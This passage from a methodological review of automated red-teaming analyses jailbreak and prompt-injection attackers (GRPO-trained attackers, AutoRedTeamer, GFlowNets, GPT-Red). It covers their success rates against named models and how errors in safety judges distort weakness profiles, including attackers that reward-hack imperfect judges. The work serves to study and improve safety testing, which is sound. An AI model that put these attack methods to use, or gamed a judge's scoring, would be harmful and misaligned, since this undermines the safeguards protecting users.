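The frozen target is the best test of whether training produces a profile of the target's weaknesses, because the attacker faced the same model throughout. The attacker eventually began more than 80% of its attacks with the same four words, although other openings succeeded only 13 percentage points less often. Its most common style alternated between hypothetical framing and format transformation, so the unchanged model's apparent main weakness depended on when in training the attacks were examined.

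Tava used these runs to test six explanations for the narrowing. The attacker narrowed sooner against the frozen target than against the changing one and ended at almost the same level. The narrowing therefore doesn't depend on the target learning to block most attacks, though a changing target may delay it. The half-rate attacker made only small updates and still lost 30% of its diversity, so large, erratic updates aren't required either. The cap of 512 attacks per update also seems an unlikely cause, because the selected attacks were about as diverse as the full set. Part of the decline is a measurement effect, again because the attacks grew longer.

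The remaining two explanations, that some attacks have a persistent edge and that the reward reinforces it, work together. Over iterations 2 to 12, an attack succeeded about 13 to 14 percentage points more often if its nearest neighbor from the previous iteration had succeeded. The advantage was the same size whether or not the target was training. Successful attacks were also closer together than the full set of attacks in all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, including the first. An attacker that imitates its successes therefore copies a narrower set of attacks than it wrote.

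Tava concludes from this that narrowing appears to start with the success-only reward. That is probably right, and the mathematics of GRPO predicts it, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because no run used a different reward and Tava didn't measure whether an update made a given successful attack more likely. The evidence at the level of styles is weak. A style's overrepresentation among successes barely predicted growth in its share at the next update, with correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01 in the earlier runs. That overrepresentation could also result from the judge, which was a single classifier, rather than from the target.

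The gap between 0.496 and 0.891 is also less certain than it looks, because each condition was run only once. Those two runs had identical settings until the target's first update, yet their ADRs were already 0.16 apart by then. The three earlier co-trained runs had ADRs of 0.70 to 0.76 at the same stage, so 0.891 was unusually high. Still, 0.496 was well below all of them. Both studies are by the same author and use the same pair of fairly small models.

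### AutoRedTeamer's memory

An attacker can also learn without changing its weights. In *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, March 2025), a language model picks attacks from a library using a memory of each one's past success rate and cost. Against GPT-4o, its attacks succeeded on 69% of requests with the memory and 43% without it.

They also compared the attacks the agent chose against Llama-3.1-70B for the first and last tenths of the requests. Human-written jailbreaks were more common in the last tenth, which they interpret as the agent learning which attacks work. That is plausible, but each tenth contains only 24 requests, and the requests differ between the two.

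The resources an attack uses also influenced the agent's choices. PAIR, the iterative attack described earlier, succeeded on 60% of requests on its own, close to the best single attack's 63%. Yet the agent rarely chose it as a follow-up. Zhou and colleagues attribute such omissions to high resource use or low success, and resource use is the likelier reason for PAIR. Someone who saw only the agent's choices would wrongly conclude that the model resists PAIR.

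Zhou and colleagues tested each of the ten best combinations separately on the benchmark, because the success rates learned in the memory "may not match the real ASR on all prompts". The best combination reached 83%. It is sensible to have the adaptive attacker propose candidates and a separate test measure them. They also warn that the system may overfit to one model or test setup and find exploits that don't generalize.

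### Sampling in proportion to reward

One alternative is to train the attacker as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each prompt with probability proportional to its reward, instead of producing the highest-scoring prompt as often as possible. If one prompt succeeds 60% of the time and another 30%, an ideal GFlowNet would produce the first twice as often. Its prompt frequencies would then reflect relative success rates, which a GRPO attacker's frequencies distort.

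Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, brought the method to red teaming. Their reward combines how toxic the target's reply is with how natural the prompt looks:

R(x) = toxicity(x)^(1/β) × p₀(x)^(1/γ)

Toxicity is an average score from a classifier, taken on a logarithmic scale, and p₀(x) is again the starting model's probability of writing the prompt. β and γ control how strongly each factor counts. With β = 1, doubling the toxicity score doubles the prompt's frequency. With β = 0.1, the same doubling multiplies the frequency by 1,024. Lee and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 1 and found that the balance between success and diversity was very sensitive to the choice.

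Even with both settings at 1, the mix of styles would reflect how often the starting model writes each style as well as the target's weaknesses. Suppose the starting model writes role play six times as often as misspelling, and both succeed 5% of the time. The ideal GFlowNet would also write role play six times as often. Dividing each style's frequency by its starting frequency would recover the relative success rates. A tester could also get these by sampling from the untrained attacker and counting successes, but that would be slow if successes were rare.

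The version that worked best in practice drops proportional sampling. Lee and colleagues save every prompt that exceeds a minimum toxicity and a minimum naturalness, then retrain the attacker on all of them with equal weight. Against the small model Gemma-2b, this raised the share of prompts that drew toxic replies from 12% to 85%. However, equal weighting means that a prompt that barely passes the thresholds counts as much as one that always works.

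GFlowNets also have trouble reaching their theoretical optimum. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, attribute this partly to the need to estimate the total reward over all possible prompts. Their method avoids the estimate by comparing pairs of prompts, and they prove that it has the same optimum. They tested it and several other attackers on Qwen2.5-1.5B, sampling 1,024 attacks from each and grouping similar successes together:

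| Attacker | Success rate | Distinct successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 92% | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty reward | 37% | 4 |
| Rainbow Teaming's archive | 66% | 33 |
| GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

Three of these attackers succeed more than 90% of the time against the same model, yet the number of distinct weaknesses they appear to find ranges from 3 to 134. In another test, within a single method, changing only how the reward handled unnatural text moved the count from 0 to 108. Kwon and colleagues say that the main goal in red teaming is to discover diverse attacks that work, not to match the reward distribution perfectly. That goal is reasonable for an attacker, but it doesn't ensure that the frequencies of the attacks it finds are meaningful.

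The frequencies would still reflect what the judge scores highly. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026) swapped one safety classifier for another while keeping the attacker and target models the same. With Llama Guard as the judge, attacks were more successful but less varied in Turkish, and less successful but more varied in English.

### Rewards for novelty and coverage

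Curiosity-driven red teaming, which Hong and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a reward for prompts that differ from earlier ones. This can keep an attacker from repeating itself, but it makes the frequencies harder to interpret, because the reward pushes the attacker away from styles it has already used even if they still work. When Lee and colleagues tried the method against Gemma-2b and Llama-2-7b, it found no prompts that drew toxic replies, while their own method found many.

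An attacker can vary its wording without varying its strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways to keep the attacker's word choices more random. One improved diversity slightly but was hard to tune, and the other stabilized the randomness but left the dominant strategy unchanged. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that attackers can satisfy diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies, and proposes rewarding strategies that earlier attacks haven't covered. ADR has a related weakness because it measures distance between texts. In one of Tava's three original runs, the mix of styles became more even while attacks within each style grew more alike.

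*CoFiBreak* (2026) also rewards variety in strategies, using a fixed list of categories. Against frontier models, it found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the strongest earlier method. Such an attacker gives a tester a longer list of strategies that work, but doesn't show how often each one works. As with an empty cell on a search map, a model may still be vulnerable to a strategy that is missing from an attacker's results. Some of the strategies that the earlier method never settled on would have worked.

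## Attacker skill

A role-play attack can fail because the target resists role play or because the attacker wrote it badly, and the log records a failure either way. An attack style may therefore look like a weakness of the target because the attacker writes it well, or look safe because the attacker writes it badly or refuses to write it.

### Red-Bandit with and without trained experts

In one experiment, Ziakas and colleagues varied the attacker's skill while keeping the same target, Llama-3.1-8B. They compared Red-Bandit's trained style experts with the plain Mistral-7B model, which received the style only as an instruction. For both, they chose styles either with an epsilon-greedy bandit or at random, and measured success on the first attempt.

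| Writer of the attacks | Success with random styles | Success with the bandit | Gain from the bandit | Entropy of the bandit's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 38.5% | 50.9% | 12.4 points | 0.65 |
| Trained experts | 55.8% | 58.7% | 2.9 points | 0.67 |

Normalized entropy measures how evenly the attacker spread its attempts across ten styles. It is 0 if the attacker used only one style and 1 if it used all ten equally often. The bandit concentrated its choices about equally with both writers but gained four times as much with the untrained one.

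The gain depends on how much better the favored styles are:

gain = Σ ( f(a) − 1/K ) μ(a)

Here f(a) is style a's share of the attempts, μ(a) is its success rate, and K is the number of styles. Suppose one style led and the other nine split the remaining attempts equally. An entropy of 0.65 would give the leading style 62% of the attempts, and an entropy of 0.67 would give it 60%. To produce the reported gains, its success rate would have to exceed that of the others by about 24 percentage points with the untrained writer, but only about 6 with the trained experts. Nearly the same frequencies can therefore occur whether the styles' success rates differ by a lot or a little.

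Training raised the success rate by 17.3 points when styles were chosen at random, but by only 7.8 points when the bandit chose them. The most likely explanation is that the untrained attack model wrote several styles badly and training mostly improved those. If so, Llama-3.1-8B had seemed resistant to those styles when it had only been tested with badly written examples of them. But the experts may also have become more alike, because the classifier that rewarded them checked only whether a prompt was unsafe, not whether it was still in the assigned style.

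The evidence is thin. The percentages correspond to 40, 53, 58 and 61 successes on 104 test requests, so the bandit's gain with trained experts is three requests. The difference between the two gains is about as large as its standard error, treating the four runs as independent samples. Ziakas and colleagues also don't report which styles the bandit favored in each version, so its favorites may have differed between the two writers.

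The experts trained without any target, so they can't have become especially good at attacking one target in the comparison. Their skill can still differ between styles, and a prompt that a classifier flags as unsafe won't necessarily get past a target.

Ziakas and colleagues suggest that the bandit could also choose among whole red-teaming methods or even human red-teamers. If the arms were people, most readers would take the selection frequencies as a ranking of the red-teamers. Each of Red-Bandit's arms combines an attack style with an expert model that writes in that style, so its selection frequencies are also partly a ranking of the experts.

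### Attackers that refuse or give themselves away

Some models refuse to act as attackers. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which describes a system for long jailbreak conversations, used only attackers from the Qwen-3 family because most of the other instruction-tuned models refused the role. When Llama-3.3-70B was the attacker, some runs failed because it refused in a format the program couldn't read. Other runs continued for many turns without a real jailbreak attempt.

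If a log counts the attacker's refusals as failed attacks, the target appears to have resisted attacks it never received. Suppose competent attacks succeed against a target 40% of the time, whatever the topic. If the attacker refuses half of the fraud requests and a tenth of the others, the measured success rates will be 20% for fraud and 36% for everything else. The log should therefore record the attacker's refusals separately.

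An attacker can also be willing but unskilled. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) had four reasoning models try to jailbreak nine target models, using 70 harmful requests and ten-turn conversations. For each attacker, they measured the share of requests for which at least one target gave a reply with the highest harm score. The share was 90% for DeepSeek-R1, 87% for Grok 3 Mini, 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 13% for Qwen3 235B.

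The targets' results varied as much as the attackers'. With all four attackers combined, DeepSeek-V3 gave a maximally harmful reply on 90% of the requests and Claude 4 Sonnet on 3%. If Qwen3 had been the only attacker, no target could have scored above 13%, and most of the difference between those two models would have disappeared.

Qwen3 failed largely through its own mistakes. It often revealed its tactics to the target, and sometimes it confused its role and tried to prevent a jailbreak. The targets refused it 2,003 times, compared with 801 to 1,236 times for the other attackers. The number of refusals here depends a good deal on Qwen3's skill as an attacker, as well as on the targets.

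Hagendorff and colleagues also tabulated the attackers' persuasive strategies. Flattery and rapport-building appeared in 85% of cases, educational or research framing in 69% and hypothetical framing in 66%. These strategies largely matched those listed in the attackers' instructions, so the frequencies don't show that the targets were especially weak to flattery.

Changing only the attacker model's instructions can change which requests succeed. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested PAIR, the iterative attack described earlier, with three sets of instructions for the attacker model. Against Mistral-7B, the best set succeeded on 69% of the requests, and the three together succeeded on 88%. So 19% of the requests failed with the best set but succeeded with at least one of the others.

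Attackers also vary in how many different approaches they try. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), several models each made 100 attempts to break into the same computer system. The three that ran at the same temperature, a setting that controls randomness, used 48, 69 and 98 distinct sequences of steps. These were penetration tests rather than jailbreaks, and 23 runs by the most varied attacker hit the step limit. Still, the target never changed, so it can't explain the differences.

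### Success and the capability gap

In the largest study of attacker skill, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the safety training from 22 attacker models so that refusals wouldn't count as lack of skill. They then tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets on 50 harmful requests, using four attack methods and keeping the best success rate for each pair.

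They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score. Against a given target, success depended on the gap between the two models:

logit(ASR) = k × [ logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score) ] + b

where logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) ), the logarithm of the odds. Panfilov and colleagues fitted k and b separately for each target. Their median curve has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, which gives these success rates for two hypothetical attackers and two hypothetical targets:

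| | Target scoring 40% | Target scoring 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker scoring 30% | 17% | 5% |
| Attacker scoring 60% | 65% | 31% |

Against the target that scores 40%, changing the attacker raises the success rate from 17% to 65%. The stronger attacker succeeds more often against the stronger target than the weaker attacker does against the weaker target. A tester who used a different attacker on each model could easily rank the models in the wrong order.

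Four early Llama models were much more robust than their exam scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues suspect that safety training is the reason. A weakness profile should detect this kind of difference between targets, which was visible here because many attackers were tested against many targets.

Crescendo, an attack that escalates a request over several turns, did well when its developers introduced it. Panfilov and colleagues attribute that success to the use of GPT-4 as the attacker. In their study, where every method had the same attackers and query budget, Crescendo did worse overall than PAIR and tree search. It did better than both on the more robust targets, however, so the best method also depended on the target.

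Skill probably has several dimensions. In the same study, attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores on the social-science parts of the exam. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers draw on psychological insight and persuasion, though the correlation doesn't prove this.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) links success at prompt injection to a different skill, the ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Prompt injections are instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Several attackers used the same database of strategies against the same target, Gemini 4 Argon, yet their success largely tracked this skill. An attacker that is good at persuasion but poor at code could therefore make a target look weak to emotional appeals and safe from technical attacks, while an attacker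 with the opposite strengths could suggest the reverse.

### GPT-Red

Panfilov and colleagues warn that their curve may not hold for attackers with special training, because exam scores don't measure that training. The best-documented example of such an attacker since then is GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) made it by training GPT-5.5 with reinforcement learning to attack a varied group of defender models. GPT-5.5 without this training is therefore a natural baseline.

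OpenAI compared GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 with human red-teamers on a replica of a 2025 prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it on the target. It did much better when it could query the target, though not as well as GPT-Red.

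GPT-5.1 fails in 13% or 84% of the same scenarios, depending on the attacker. Not all of the difference is due to skill, since GPT-5.5 improved just by gaining access to the target. GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 at equal numbers of queries, which suggests that training made it more skillful, but it also tended to use more queries.

The 13% pools the results of all the human red-teamers, so it doesn't show how much individuals differed. The best of them may have done far better than average. If so, a human-made profile would depend on the people chosen, much as an automated one depends on the model chosen. Wallace and colleagues also caution that GPT-Red isn't always better than people, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it doesn't. Similarly, Panfilov and colleagues note that automated attackers in general have missed some strategies that people discovered and that work on many models.

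An attacker's skill matters most on hard tasks. In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each made three runs at ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. A profile based on GPT-5.5 alone would have listed several of the agent's weaknesses as strengths.

A skilled attacker may also find an attack style that nobody has listed. OpenAI reports that an early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack whose success rate on GPT-5.1 reached 95% or more. A bandit algorithm choosing among older styles would never have tried that class, however vulnerable the target was to it.

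GPT-5.6 is much harder for GPT-Red to break, with a success rate below 4% in the competition scenarios. But OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the low rate may partly be specific to this pair of models. The human attacks from the competition also failed when OpenAI replayed them, which suggests a broader improvement, although those attacks were not written for GPT-5.6. Chouldechova and colleagues treat attacks developed on the target and attacks transferred from another model as different conditions, and success under one doesn't estimate success under the other.

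### A crossed design

A tester can separate attacker skill from model weakness with a crossed design, in which several attackers each write attacks in every style for every target. The invented results below cover two attackers and two models. Each percentage is one attacker's success rate with one style on one model.

| | Role play, model X | Role play, model Y | Misspelling, model X | Misspelling, model Y |
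|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 70% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Attacker 2 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Average | 50% | 30% | 35% | 35% |

A tester who used only Attacker 1 would report that model X is weak to role play and fairly resistant to misspelling, while a tester who used only Attacker 2 would report the opposite.

For each style, every success rate is the sum of four numbers:

success rate = overall average + target part + attacker part + interaction

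The target part is a model's average minus the overall average for that style, and the attacker part is an attacker's average minus that same overall average. The interaction is whatever remains.

| Percentage points | Role play | Misspelling |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 40 | 35 |
| Target part, X and Y | +10 and −10 | 0 and 0 |
| Attacker part, 1 and 2 | +15 and −15 | −5 and +5 |
| Interaction, Attacker 1 on X | +5 | −10 |

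Attacker 1's 70% with role play on model X is 40 + 10 + 15 + 5, where the last term is the interaction between attacker and model. The interaction is also +5 for Attacker 2 on model Y, but it is −5 for Attacker 1 on Y and Attacker 2 on X.

A weakness profile can include the target part, which here is that model X fails under role play 20 points more often than model Y, averaged over these two attackers. The attacker part describes the attackers, so it doesn't belong in the profile. The interaction belongs there only if the profile names the attacker. For example, Attacker 2's misspellings work better on X than on Y, but Attacker 1's work better on Y, so neither model is more vulnerable to misspelling in general.

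The overall averages are harder to attribute to either the models or the attackers. Role play succeeds 40% of the time and misspelling 35%. Models in general may be more vulnerable to role play, or both attackers may write it better. Crossing can't distinguish these explanations, because some attacker has to write every prompt in a given style. This problem mostly affects comparisons between styles on the same target, rather than between targets on the same style. The claim that role play is model X's main weakness compares styles, so it holds only for the attackers in the test.

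Real results show both kinds of attacker effect. Wallace and colleagues tested successive versions of their attacker against successive versions of a defender. Later attackers did better against nearly every defender, so the improvement is mostly in the attacker part. In another experiment, they tried the attacks that an early version of GPT-Red had found against each of nine models on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which is evidence of interaction.

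Whether attacker skill and target interact can depend on the scale used. In the table based on Panfilov and colleagues' curve, success rates on the two targets differ by 12 points for the weaker attacker and 34 for the stronger one. But the odds of success are about four times as high on the weaker target for both attackers, so there is no interaction on the logit scale. A tester should choose the scale before looking at the results.

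Adaptive attackers tend to leave some cells of such a table empty. *RedTWIZ* (2025) used a UCB planner to attack five anonymous models. One strategy succeeded in 28.5% of 49 attempts on one model, 66.7% of 48 on another and 8.3% of 12 on a third, but the planner never tried it on the other two. A crossed test should give every combination the same requests and number of attempts.

The attacker also has to stay the same across targets. In *ACEA* (2026), an arena for testing attackers against defenses, attacks in the same matchup succeeded in none of the rounds on one target and 70% on another. Both results came from the same version of the attacker, but a different version attacked another of the four targets, so differences involving that target could come from the attacker or the target.

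Two attackers are enough to expose a problem but too few to generalize from. With 100 attempts in each cell of the invented example, sampling error on the role-play target part would be only about 2 points, but that figure applies only to these two attackers. The models differed by 30 points with one attacker and 10 with the other. A 95% confidence interval for attackers in general would be 20 points plus or minus 127, which covers every possible difference. With five attackers and the same average and spread, it would be 20 plus or minus 18. The attackers would also have to differ substantially from one another, since five versions of one model are likely to write the same styles badly.

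## Errors in the judge that rewards the attacker

In an adaptive attack, a judge's errors distort the logged success rate for each style. They also influence which style the attacker tries next, because the judge's verdict is the attacker's reward.

The measured success rate of a style depends on its true rate, w(a), and on two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation:

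measured rate = sensitivity × w(a) + false-positive rate × (1 − w(a))

Suppose misspelling and role play each succeed 30% of the time, and the judge recognizes 90% of the successes under both. It wrongly counts 2% of the failures under misspelling and 15% of those under role play, perhaps because a story about a crime can sound harmful without containing any real help. The measured rates are then:

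misspelling: 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.284

role play: 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.375

The two styles work equally well, but the attacker measures a gap of 9 points. With only these two styles and 1,040 attempts, a UCB attacker would spend about 74% of its attempts on role play. In a run ten times as long, it would spend about 90%. An epsilon-greedy attacker with ε = 0.1 would use role play 95% of the time while role play led. Longer runs reduce sampling error but not judge error, so they make the attacker favor role play more strongly even though it works no better.

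An attacker trained by reinforcement learning would exaggerate this false gap even more, as it does with small real ones.

False positives matter most when real successes are rare. If both styles worked only 2% of the time, the same judge would report success rates of 3.8% for misspelling and 16.5% for role play. Against a well-defended model, a ranking of styles may therefore mostly reflect how often the judge mistakes failed attacks in each style for successes.

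### Uniform and uneven error

If the judge has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate for every style, its errors shrink the gaps without changing the order:

measured gap = (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × true gap

A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 15% shrinks a true gap of 20 points between two styles' success rates to 15. The attacker then needs roughly 1.8 times as many attempts to detect the gap with the same confidence, but the better style still has the higher measured rate on average. The individual rates remain wrong, however. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low success rates and understates high ones.

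A judge with the same error rate for every attack style can still change how the styles rank if some get more attempts per request. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies. If an attack draws 50 replies per request, and the errors are independent, that judge will count 39.5% of the requests as broken even if every attempt failed. An attack that draws one reply per request would score 1%. Search attackers have a similar problem when they keep the highest-scoring prompt in each cell, because this favors prompts that the judge scored too high by mistake.

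When a judge's errors vary between targets, its overall accuracy isn't enough to tell whether a comparison is fair. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two targets that both fail 50% of the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. It follows that the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on the first target, but 90% and 30% on the second.

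They also cite a published case in which changing the judge reversed which of two targets looked more vulnerable. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

### Replies written as stories

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether the style of a reply alone affects the judge's verdict. They took 100 replies, half of which human annotators had labelled harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports or stories. New human labels matched the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed whether the replies were harmful.

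Four safety judges then scored the original and rewritten replies. Stories caused the largest errors. The last column below shows the formula's result for an attack style with a true success rate of 30%.

| Judge | Harmful replies missed, original → story | Harmless replies flagged, original → story | Measured rate for a true 30%, original → story |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 42% → 29% |
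| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 22% → 12% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 38% → 31% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 37% → 42% |

Role play and hypotheticals probably lead many targets to answer in story form. If so, these styles would appear less effective when the HarmBench classifier rewards the attacker and slightly more effective when Llama Guard does. But the samples are small. The 24-point rise for the HarmBench classifier is 12 replies out of 50, and the 6-point rise for Llama Guard is three.

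Missed successes are harder to discover afterward than false positives. If the judge misses a style's successes, the attacker soon abandons that style, which leaves few replies in it to recheck. When the judge rewards false positives, the attacker keeps producing more of them, so there are many to recheck.

In Nguyen and colleagues' results, two judges disagreed widely about which attack styles worked. A fine-tuned classifier gave translation attacks a success rate of 62.7% and nested-fiction attacks a rate of 0%. A language model following a written rubric gave translation attacks 2.7% and nested-fiction attacks 37.3%. Two attackers, each rewarded by a different one of these judges, would probably settle on different styles.

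Part of the explanation is that many replies to the translation attacks didn't answer the request. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 50 final replies from Vicuna, and 31 of them only translated the request back into English. But they didn't have a full set of human labels, and they caution that disagreement between judges doesn't prove which one is wrong.

### FAR.AI's error rates by topic

Topic can also affect a judge. For the FAR.AI report *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked an automated judge against human labels for 600 jailbreak attempts. The judge combined three evaluators, all using GPT-5.4-mini. One rated how fully the reply complied, another rated its relevance to the request, and the third measured how many items from a list of harmful details the reply contained. A reply counted as a success only if it passed all three.

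| Topic | Real successes missed | 95% interval | Failures wrongly counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 33.3% (20 of 60) | 23–46% | 0 of 20 |
| Explosives | 26.9% (14 of 52) | 17–40% | 1 of 85 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 22.9% (11 of 48) | 13–37% | 2 of 91 |
| Chemistry | 19.0% (8 of 42) | 10–33% | 5 of 66 |
| Cyber | 11.4% (5 of 44) | 5–24% | 0 of 92 |

If half the attacks in biology and half in cyber succeeded, this judge would count about 33% of the biology attacks and 44% of the cyber attacks as successful. A profile by topic would wrongly show the target to be better protected in biology, and an attacker free to choose its topic would gradually shift toward cyber.

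Comparisons between targets look safer, because the judge missed similar shares of the real successes on the only two models that had any in the sample, 24.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% on Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues don't break the errors down by attack technique, so their results don't show how much the judge would distort a ranking of techniques.

The final error rates are probably somewhat too low. After the first round of labeling, reviewers rechecked the 84 replies where the judge and the human label disagreed and changed 18 labels to match the judge. They didn't recheck the replies where the two agreed, so any mistakes the human and the judge shared stayed in the data.

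The sampling method matters more. For Gemini and Grok, Timm and colleagues picked roughly equal numbers of replies that the judge had accepted and rejected. Of the 206 rejected replies, 58 (28%) were real successes. In a full run, a judge will often reject far more replies than it accepts, so it will miss a larger share of the real successes. If it accepted only 20% of replies, and the same shares of accepted and rejected replies were real successes, it would miss about 54% of the real successes, compared with 23.6% in the labeled sample.

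### Human labels on attacked models

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looks at judges under conditions closer to those of an adaptive attack. The researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request, with small random changes each time. GCG-REINFORCE uses a judge's scores to optimize text added to the prompt. According to the paper, the other three attacks (direct requests, PAIR and ordinary GCG) ran without feedback from a judge.

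People used a five-point scale to rate 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT, an automated judge, had flagged as harmful. A rating of three or more counted as harmful. To test four other judges, the researchers drew a sample of 2,746 replies, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of attack and model.

On that sample, the judges were often close to chance. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to direct requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the threshold didn't help much. On replies from Llama-3.1-8B, a judge called JailJudge scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one 64% of the time for GCG and 48% for GCG-REINFORCE, where guessing would give 50%. This fits the idea that optimizing against a judge makes replies harder to judge, although it is only one comparison.

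The sample was unusually difficult because StrongREJECT had already misjudged every harmless reply in it. It left out the plain refusals that most judges recognize easily. The accuracy figures therefore don't apply to all the replies in an attack log, but they suggest that a second judge may have trouble judging the replies for which a first judge rewarded the attacker.

The paper is also inconsistent about how many flagged replies were harmful. It counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless replies but reports 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless, the reverse of what the counts give. The counts are probably correct, since the paper also reports that replies became less common toward the harmful end of the scale. If so, only 22% of the replies that StrongREJECT had flagged were harmful.

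The human ratings stayed roughly flat as the attacks progressed. The researchers suggest that optimization may be following noise in the judge instead of making the replies more harmful. But people rated only flagged replies, so we can't tell from the ratings whether harmful replies became more common. An attack might turn many refusals into harmful answers without making the average flagged answer more harmful. The appendix similarly suggests that attacks mainly break down refusals.

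If the attacks had become better at fooling the judge, the flagged replies should have become less harmful, and there was no clear sign of that either. Still, the result shows that successes late in a run deserve no more trust than early ones. The fact that an attacker has converged on a style is therefore poor evidence that its successes are real.

Judge errors can change how attacks rank. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but it fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that were harmful. This correction is rough because it ignores successes the judge missed and treats success on each request as if it depended on one flagged reply.

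### Red-Bandit's argument against reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that automated attackers often do this, because the scoring function is an imperfect stand-in for real success.

Ziakas and colleagues argue that Red-Bandit doesn't have this problem. Llama Guard models supply its rewards, but the published success rates come from a search for refusal phrases and from the HarmBench classifier. They reason that if the attacker had merely learned to score well on Llama Guard, it would have failed on these independent metrics.

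That argument is reasonable for overall success, but it doesn't support the ranking of styles. In the example with two equally effective styles, an attacker given ten independent attempts at each of a set of equally hard requests would succeed on 97% of them whichever styles it used. A perfect independent judge would confirm the 97%, but that wouldn't show that the attacker preferred role play because of errors in the judge that rewarded the attacker.

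The ranking could even be backward. Suppose style A succeeds 60% of the time and style B 50%. If the judge that rewards the attacker has a sensitivity of 90% for both styles, but a false-positive rate of 2% for A and 40% for B, the measured success rates are 55% for A and 65% for B. The attacker would favor B and still break nearly every request within ten attempts.

The independent metrics are also weaker evidence than they seem, even for overall success. The search for refusal phrases is the type of test that gave Nguyen and colleagues' translation attacks a success rate of 96.0%. The HarmBench classifier is a better check, but Ziakas and colleagues used it to score Red-Bandit only on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen models, while the table of style frequencies covers Llama-3.1-8B and three GPT models.

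Ziakas and colleagues report in their appendix that they tried GPT-4o as an evaluator but dropped its results because it often rejected attacks they considered successful, especially when the reply looked harmless in form. Their example is a reply to a hypothetical about stealing a car, which only explains how to study vehicle theft by defining a scope, gathering data and analyzing it. The reply gives no method for stealing a car, so GPT-4o's verdict of "safe" seems defensible.

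Whichever side is right about that reply, the disagreement depends on the attack style, and the small Llama Guard model that rewards the bandit could have similar biases. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a guard classifier's verdicts inflated the apparent success of encoding and code attacks by 41–68%. Red-Bandit's styles don't include encodings, so the effect there may differ in size. Ziakas and colleagues could test for such biases by reporting each style's success under a second judge, and which styles the bandit chooses when that judge supplies the reward.

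### Relabeling and correcting the rates

A tester can check whether the judge errs more on some styles than others by having people relabel a random sample of replies for each style. The sample should include replies the judge rejected, because checking only the accepted ones can't reveal successes the judge missed. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judge performance separately for each target and attack method.

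If the judge's error rates are known, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true success rate:

estimated w(a) = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the running example, it gives (0.284 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 0.30 for misspelling and (0.375 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.30 for role play, so the false gap disappears.

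Using the same error rates to correct every style can make the comparison between them less accurate. The average false-positive rate in the example is 8.5%. Correcting both styles with that figure gives 24.4% for misspelling and 35.6% for role play, which widens the gap from 9 percentage points to 11.

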